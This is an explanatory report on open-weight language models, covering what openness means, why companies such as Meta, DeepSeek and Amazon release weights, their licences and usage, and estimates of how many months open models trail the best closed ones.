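# Open-weight language models and the debate over whether they speed progress toward general intelligence

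## What is an open-weight model, and what would it mean for one to move the frontier?

A language model is an AI model that reads and writes text. It is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

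Some people think that releasing open-weight models brings forward the day when AI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others doubt that models which trail the leaders can speed the leaders up. But "speeding up AI" can refer to several different effects, and a release can have one of them without the others.

### Weights and how a model gets them

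A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple processing units. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together, determine what the model produces from a given input.

During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting them slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns from enormous quantities of text and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into something more useful, such as an assistant that answers questions. It includes fine-tuning,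 which is further training on new data to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it better at legal drafting. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and penalises bad ones.

Training a language model is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one training run at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. The model has 32 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for pre-training and related stages and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the training method. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions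 of dollars. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained model without paying those development costs again.

Distillation is another way to save money. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned other models on the written reasoning of R1, a large model it had built. Since distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, a closed model can also serve as a teacher.

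Inference is running a finished model to compute an output from an input. It also takes chips, and more of them when the model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Someone who downloads weights gets only a model and has to find or build the other components.

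### What a download contains, and who controls it

A typical open-weight release includes the weights, the architecture, code for running the model and usually a technical report. It usually omits the training data and the full training code. With the released files, a person can run the model, fine-tune it and examine its internal workings, but cannot retrain it from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

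Undisclosed training data can mislead researchers. Ettinger and colleagues describe this problem in reinforcement learning research, much of which starts from open-weight models whose developers have not released the training data. If that data included the test questions, rewarding the model at random can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. A researcher who cannot inspect the data may mistake the higher score for a discovery about training methods.

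Downloading a model also changes who controls it. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can see requests and refuse some of them, block a customer, filter harmful outputs, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. A developer loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone else holds. It cannot recall the copy or make the holder install a corrected version, and the holder can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a model down, though determined users can still find copies elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual misuse.

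Many users choose open-weight models because of this loss of central control. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a research group can keep using the same version for years.

Many people use open-weight models without downloading anything, because hosting companies run the weights and sell access. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many such hosts as well as to closed models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, according to Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A host can monitor and refuse requests much as a closed developer can, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same model through another host or run it privately.

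### Degrees of openness

Openness is a matter of degree, and it has several parts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, warn against calling a model open on the strength of a single feature, such as its licence. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale, which runs roughly as follows:

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
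|---|---|---|
| An app or website | Use the model through that interface only | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| A programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| A programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 |
| Weights | Run and modify the model on their own machines | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it, within the licence | BLOOM |
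| Weights, data and code, without such limits | Use, study, change and share everything | Olmo |

Some releases fall between categories. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. Licences also differ. Some let people do almost anything with the weights, while others add conditions, such as requiring a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue.

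"Open-source AI" is a stricter term than "open weights", although people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

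The definition lets a developer describe some training data, such as medical records, without releasing it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this compromise, arguing that a rule requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to the small body of material that anyone may legally share. People who want the stricter rule reply that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without its data.

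Even with this allowance, most "open" models do not meet the definition. When volunteers tried it out, an early version of Olmo passed, as did Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certifications, and the models are now old. But Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about data the definition requires. A permissive licence does not supply that information, since it covers only the files the developer chose to publish. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey had a licence the Initiative approves,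 but that alone did not make them open-source AI.

Disclosure of training data has become rarer as open models have spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that 79.3% of downloads in 2022 went to models with disclosed training data, compared with 39% in 2025. These figures include image and speech models as well as language models. Critics use the term "open-washing" for presenting models with undisclosed training data as open source. Liesenfeld (2025) made this accusation against the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its Mistral 3 models but kept the training data secret.

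Some projects are fully open, mostly those with smaller models. The Olmo 3 release includes the training data, the code, the training logs and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to text it learned from. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similarly complete release of a model trained on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents the newest example, a set of five small models with 1,707 checkpoints. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips, which a university laboratory could manage.

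### Raising, hastening and spreading the frontier

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached by a given date. Its position can depend on whether the definition includes models that laboratories have built but not released, since one of these may be more capable than any model the public can use.

A release could affect the frontier in three ways. It raises the frontier if the new model is better than every existing one. It hastens the frontier if it leads someone, not necessarily its developer, to reach a later level sooner than they otherwise would have. And it spreads the frontier if it gives more people access to capabilities at or near the top.

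Suppose that the best closed model scores 100 on some test and a new open-weight model scores 90. The new model does not itself raise the frontier, but its technical report might describe a training method that the leading laboratory had missed. If the laboratory adopts the method and reaches 110 in March instead of June, the release has brought that advance forward by three months. The release may also give people a model of a quality they could not previously afford or obtain.

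Open-weight models have occasionally raised the public frontier on particular tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, debuted first in a ranking of models for writing website code, in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote which code. K3 did not lead across a wider range of tasks. Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 was 92 points ahead on the Elo rating scale in a comparison of professional knowledge work, which on the usual version of that scale means winning about 63 of every 100 direct comparisons. Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places in a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on September 1, 2026, and open models held the next four.

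Even when an open-weight model does come first, the frontier rises because of the model's training. The same model would have scored just as well if Moonshot had kept the weights and sold access. Blaming or crediting openness for the advance requires showing that, without the plan to release the model, the developer would have built it later or not at all.

Whether a release hastens progress is harder to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with a world in which the release never occurred. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, report that their improvements to the training software for Olmo 3 made reinforcement learning four times faster, and they published the code. A leading laboratory that lacked those improvements could adopt them and finish its next model earlier, even though Olmo 3 is far from the frontier, but the release would save no time if the laboratory already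 had something as good. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which is the case, since leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

The spread of open-weight models is easier to observe. Developers had built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen by late 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face. That count is evidence of wide reuse, but it doesn't measure how many of those models anyone uses or how good they are. Hardware also limits who can run the strongest models. Mozilla calculates that the best model able to run on one server scores ten points below the top of Mozilla's index, and the best on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Most people therefore can't run a very large model unless they pay a host, even when its weights are published and they have the right to use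 them.

Giving more people access to a model that trails the frontier can still help move the frontier. Some of the new users may make discoveries that the leading laboratories adopt, or the laboratories may spend more and move faster because cheap competitors have appeared. Someone may also fine-tune the model, or build better scaffolding for it, until it outperforms the leading models at some task.

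### What counts as general intelligence

The dispute is about when AGI will arrive, so it also depends on how people define AGI. Under the looser definition, AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a single model or a whole system must match or beat people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Neither definition includes physical work.

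The difference between "most" and "almost all" is large in practice because AI capabilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that do well on hard scientific questions but fail at some tasks that people find simple. A system could meet the "most" standard with many such failures remaining. To meet the "almost all" standard, developers would have to remove nearly all of them, which might require different research.

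How much a release could help depends on what remains to be done. If developers mainly need more chips and electricity, a release could bring AGI closer only indirectly, for instance by attracting more investment. If they still need new ideas, it matters more how many researchers can examine a capable model and experiment on it. The stricter definition covers whole systems as well as single models, so scaffolding also counts, and people can build scaffolding without the money to train a leading model.

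Both definitions set a threshold that some system will be the first to cross. Spreading existing capabilities does not by itself make that happen sooner, even if it helps or harms many people. Someone who sees AGI as a change in the whole economy, rather than as one system's abilities, could reasonably disagree, because on that view wide access to capable models is part of AGI's arrival.

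## Which companies release open weights, and why do they give them away?

Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, but the American company Meta did more than any other to establish the practice of releasing weights. A company that publishes weights lets its competitors use a model that was expensive to build. Some companies have published theirs for years, and others have stopped, started again or withheld only their best model.

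### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, for non-commercial use only. Within about a week someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. Hobbyists and start-ups that Meta had never approved were soon fine-tuning the model. That July Meta let anyone download its successor, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it commercially. Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December.

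Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 in sizes up to 405 billion parameters, was the first open-weight model that many people considered a match for the best closed ones. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, rated it as good as the leading closed models at the time. Meta also published a long paper on how it trained the model, including the difficulty of running 16,000 chips in parallel. The newsletter cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, that the paper alone may have moved the open AI ecosystem forward by three to nine months. His estimate was a quick personal judgement about open developers, who were mostly behind the frontier.

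The lead then passed to China. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 both came out that April. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-4.5. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai's GLM-5 followed in February 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Lambert (2026) calculated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by October more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one if two American models had not come out that week.

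Chinese companies do not release the weights of all their models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, but Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, the same month without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. In the United States, Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1.

### Meta's case for openness and what Meta did next

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He compared AI to operating systems. Large technology companies once sold closed versions of Unix, but the free alternative, Linux, eventually displaced them because anyone could modify it and many people improved it. Zuckerberg also did not want to depend on an AI supplier with power like Apple's, which decides what Meta may build for the iPhone and takes a share of Meta's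 App Store revenue. Meta could afford to give Llama away, he wrote, because its business did not depend on selling access to models.

Zuckerberg also argued in the essay that open models benefit the public, Time reported, because they keep power out of the hands of a few companies and because outside scrutiny makes them safer. He expected governments and large companies to have enough computing power to police people who misused the models. He argued that closing models would shut out universities and small businesses but not China, which could steal the weights. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI replied that Zuckerberg's answer to the risk of theft was to hand the technology over for free. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that some of the large actors that would do this policing are authoritarian states. Zuckerberg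 also had a political interest in open models, since lawmakers in California and Washington were considering bills that could have limited what Meta could release.

Meta soon moved away from the plan in Zuckerberg's essay. He had written that Llama would become the industry standard by being open "generation after generation", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. He had also predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. A year later, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as reported in Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). By then, Llama had fallen behind. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with Muse Spark, a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence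 Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later.

In July 2026 Meta began charging developers for access to Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as the company's first paid access to its models. The change removed one of Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons for thinking that free releases cost Meta little, which was that the company didn't sell access to its models.

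Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it distilled from Muse Spark and that can run on a laptop. *The Future is for Everyone*, a second essay Zuckerberg published the same day, argues that "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human capacity, should be spread widely instead of sitting with a few institutions. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, a supporter of open-source AI, who agreed that openness is valuable but said that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

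Meta already had better models when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would ever open that version, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A few days before the October 15 release, it had also introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model. Lambert believes Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training.

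Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them to produce each word or piece of a word. All the parameters still have to fit in memory. Meta says that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can run the model together. Two such machines are far beyond most households' budgets, but a small company could buy them.

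Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The reason could also be commercial, since customers will pay most for the best model, and Meta's conduct doesn't show which reason mattered more. Either way, Meta no longer follows the policy Zuckerberg described in 2024 and now opens models a step below its best. Other companies may behave similarly, as Habibi (2025) found that the incentive to release weights may weaken as a model gets closer to the frontier.

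### What a company gains by giving a model away

Hyperdimensional and Lambert both explain Meta's releases as a case of "commoditizing your complements". Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper petrol, for example, helps to sell cars. A company that sells one product therefore gains when its complement becomes cheaper, and may even give the complement away.

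Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can benefit when free models make AI tools cheaper for advertisers. Suppose a small shop has a marketing budget of $100 a month and spends $30 on AI tools to design its adverts and $70 on showing them on Instagram. If free models push the price of the tools down to $5, the shop can spend $95 on Instagram, which shifts $25 a month from the toolmaker to Meta. Cheap models may also lead people to post more videos or start more businesses, and both bring Meta more advertising. Meta also runs AI models in its own apps, so it saves money whenever an outside developer finds a way to run Llama or Muse more cheaply.

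OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, mainly sell access to their models. If the price of access falls towards the cost of running a model, they lose the income that pays for training the next one. Meta's releases can therefore weaken its competitors as well as help its advertising business. Time noted in 2024 that Meta's strategy had already put the two companies under financial pressure.

The theory has limits, since Meta's rivals in advertising, such as Google, benefit from cheap models too. It also better explains why Meta would publish a model it needed for its own apps anyway than why a company would train one only to give it away. Since July 2026 Meta has also had paying customers of its own. Keeping its newest models closed protects those sales, while an older open model still puts pressure on competitors' prices.

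A company may also want its model to become a standard. Developers who build on a model write software for it and learn how it behaves, and chip makers tune their products to run it. The model's owner can then use this work. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's experience with data centres, where it had published its server designs, suppliers had adopted them, and Meta had saved billions of dollars. Nolan (2026) similarly argues that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry even while rivals earned more by selling access. But a model is a less durable standard than a server design, because many programs can switch models with a few changed lines of code. Developers moved to Qwen and DeepSeek despite Llama's early popularity.

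Outside developers can also improve the company's next model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate how much this matters. Their economic model has two stages. The owner of an AI model first decides how open to make it, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. A developer's choice depends on a score, which in simplified form is:

score = A × quality + β × openness + γ × (quality × openness) + α × price + other factors

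The economists estimate the weights A, α, β and γ from data on Hugging Face and from the models' documentation. A model with a higher score wins a larger share of developers. Openness could raise or lower the score, because an open model is easier to adapt but the developer has to run and maintain it. Having more developers also leads to a better model later, because the owner learns from what they build.

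Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that companies accept the loss because they expect outside work to improve later models and attract more users. The study's main weakness is that Jamison and Yu infer this future benefit instead of observing it. They assume that companies choose the level of openness that serves them best, then calculate how large the future benefit must be to justify that choice. National prestige or extra sales of another product could also explain why companies accept the loss. And when people run private copies of a model, the developer sees only the work they publish or share, which limits what it can learn from them.

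Company leaders say openness also helps them recruit. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use, and that this helped Meta hire the best of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive. He also thought keeping a model closed would give only a short-lived advantage. Lambert, who was not an AI insider when he began working on language models, says building open ones offered him a distinctive career. All three have an interest in the matter, and Meta still hired heavily for the laboratory that built the closed Muse Spark.

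Companies that sell chips or cloud computing have a simpler reason to release weights, which is that people need hardware to run the models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Amazon has tuned it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Few organisations own hardware that can run it well, but they can rent it from Amazon. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that Amazon's standard service produces more than 400 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, while a faster version on its newest chips reaches 2,200. A customer can start with the free weights and later pay Amazon for the faster service. The chip maker Nvidia also benefits when more organisations run their own models, and it has lobbied in Washington against restrictions on Chinese open models.

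Amazon (2026) gives a different reason, saying that customers wanted the control that open weights give them to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reported that they particularly wanted a model from an American provider. Both accounts can be true, because a model that gives customers more control can also bring Amazon more business.

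American companies often cite national rivalry when explaining why they release open weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented gpt-oss as a chance for the world to build on American technology. Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that the United States should respond to Chinese models by making better open ones, and asked the government to remove obstacles such as limits on training data. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome that. These arguments are also useful to companies that want lighter regulation.

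It is harder to tell how much national strategy explains the Chinese releases. Chinese models have become popular with American companies trying to cut costs and in developing countries such as Kenya and Uganda, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). A government might want that influence, but a young company looking for foreign customers would too. Free weights let those customers try a model without first trusting a Chinese company with their data. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed suggests that commercial motives matter a good deal.

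Some people want open models for reasons that have little to do with profit. Lambert argues that openness produced much of the recent progress in AI, and that society should keep paying for it because of the long-term benefits to science. He thinks it helps safety research, and that the United States is losing its central place in the field because its leading labs have become secretive. He also questions whether any single group should be trusted to govern such a powerful technology. His argument applies best to fully open projects like Olmo, since weights alone give scientists much less to study.

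### What the licences require

A company's licence shows which uses it allows for free and which it still wants to charge for. Lambert divides licences into permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which require little more than keeping the legal notice, and custom ones with extra conditions.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the notice |
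| Open Qwen models, gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notice |
| Llama 4 | Custom | Display "Built with Llama"; follow a list of banned uses |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Separate agreement above $20 million a year in revenue; banned uses |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Separate agreement for hosting businesses above $20 million in revenue; display the name in very large products |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Security review for companies above $10 billion in revenue |
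| Muse Spark Open | Custom | Separate agreement above a revenue threshold; display "Built with Muse"; banned uses |

Revenue thresholds mainly target hosting companies. Under a permissive licence, a host can undercut the developer's own service without paying for training. A threshold lets the developer ask large hosts for a share of their income while smaller users pay nothing. Lambert's article on Muse Spark Open puts that model's limit at $20 million a month across a company's whole business, but his lecture notes from five days later describe a $20 million limit for hosting services. The licence lets companies use the model for internal research and applications.

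Meta's conditions for Muse Spark Open also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely use its text to train another model. In 2024, by contrast, Meta loosened the Llama licence with version 3.1 to let developers train smaller models on its outputs. Other companies have also changed their terms. Google gave Gemma 4 a permissive licence after attaching conditions to earlier versions, while Z.ai added its security review two months after releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

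Few of these terms have been tested in court. Lambert says almost nobody displays the "Built with" labels, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He still considers complicated licences an unnecessary risk for companies trying to win users back. A large company with cautious lawyers may choose a slightly weaker model under a licence it already knows.

### Who uses open-weight models

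Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the figures exclude developers who use no models. They also don't distinguish developers who tried an open model once from those who rely on one every day.

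Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product or service. Developers most often complained about the cost of computing (27%), followed by security or legal compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, concludes that better tools would close most of the gap. The figures are consistent with this, although developers who ruled out open models from the start would not have reported these problems.

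On August 3, 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google as the company receiving the most requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Google had led for 51 weeks. DeepSeek's weekly requests had grown 12.6-fold since September 2025, while Google's had grown threefold. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter that month were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

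These numbers cover only requests made through OpenRouter. They exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly and companies that buy access straight from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably understate the use of closed models by a wide margin. They also exclude people who run open models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and many are likely to care strongly about price, which favours cheap open models. The data are a better guide to these customers' preferences than to each company's share of all AI use.

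Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese models come out first. Chinese companies may therefore lead on OpenRouter because they have offered stronger models, rather than because users prefer Chinese developers. If so, an American model of similar quality could take many of their users, which is what Amazon and Meta are both betting on.

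## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. Estimates tend to be higher on tests with secret questions than on tests with public ones. The gap also changes from week to week, shrinking when a developer releases a strong open model and then growing until the next one arrives.

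### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates the lag for each major open release by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had the same or a higher score to when the open model's weights became public.

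This only works if scores from different dates are comparable. Artificial Analysis, the testing company, keeps replacing the tests in its main Intelligence Index as they become too easy for models, so a score of 50 may mean something different from one version to the next. Raschka therefore used the company's Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to track models over time on one continuous scale.

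On that scale, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

The 64-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, and the 93-day figure measures how old the best freely available capability was in early December. Both are correct, and people who quote one against the other are not disagreeing. The gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since October 23, when the model was only 52 days behind.

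By Raschka's figures, earlier leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The gap did not steadily grow or shrink across these releases. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on December 3, was 175 days behind when it came out, which put it about three months behind the leading Chinese open-weight model.

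A short lag can go with a large difference in ability if the leaders have just made a big jump, so a lag in days does not show how much better the leading model is. On December 3, the top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same point about GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index that June. It had matched GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

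### Estimates from broad measures

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it used this index to measure how long the best open models took to match the scores of the best closed models. The lag averaged 3.5 months across score levels, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded this to about three months in its headline.

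Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was an average lag of four months from January 1 to May 28. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because four months is well inside the range of the earlier estimate and Epoch had changed its method. The first estimate averages over levels of ability. The second averages over days, so it includes the time when no newer open model has replaced an ageing one, as when Kimi's gap grew from 64 to 93 days.

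Epoch also has a lenient rule for when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Because the scores have a margin of error, it counts the two as level if the difference is not statistically significant. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to its 126. In the 2026 study, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag in the same data rose from four months to six.

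Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of tests for the whole history of language models, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They instead define three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek matched it 8.5 months later with an updated R1. Cloutier and colleagues date the third era, the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later.

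Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, partly because developers can use distillation to learn from a rival's model. Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and the result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests for the third era, and an open model took six months to pass it, a fall of less than a third from 8.5 months.

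Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At that rate, the two companies would release almost three more models in the 4.8 months that Moonshot needed to pass Opus 4.5. Open developers may therefore be getting faster at copying a given advance without getting closer to the leaders.

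### Public and private tests

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag even more than the choice of method. In April 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own selection.

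CAISI adapted its method from the statistics of school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between them into the probability that the model solves the task. When ability equals difficulty, that probability is 50%. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

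DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

The individual results show that the gap was much wider on some tests than others:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
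|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The gap between the two models is seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 34 on PortBench, a private one. Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it is too easy to separate them. Secrecy cannot explain every large gap, because the gap is also large on the hacking test, which CAISI does not list among the tests it kept private. DeepSeek's model may simply have been weaker at hacking.

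Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern over a longer period. It set score thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open one reaching each threshold. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The data are imperfect because some of the older scores came from the developers and a few of the "private" tests were not completely private.

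Artificial Analysis found something similar when it revised its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it gave more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming". In version 5 of the index, released in October, tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12.

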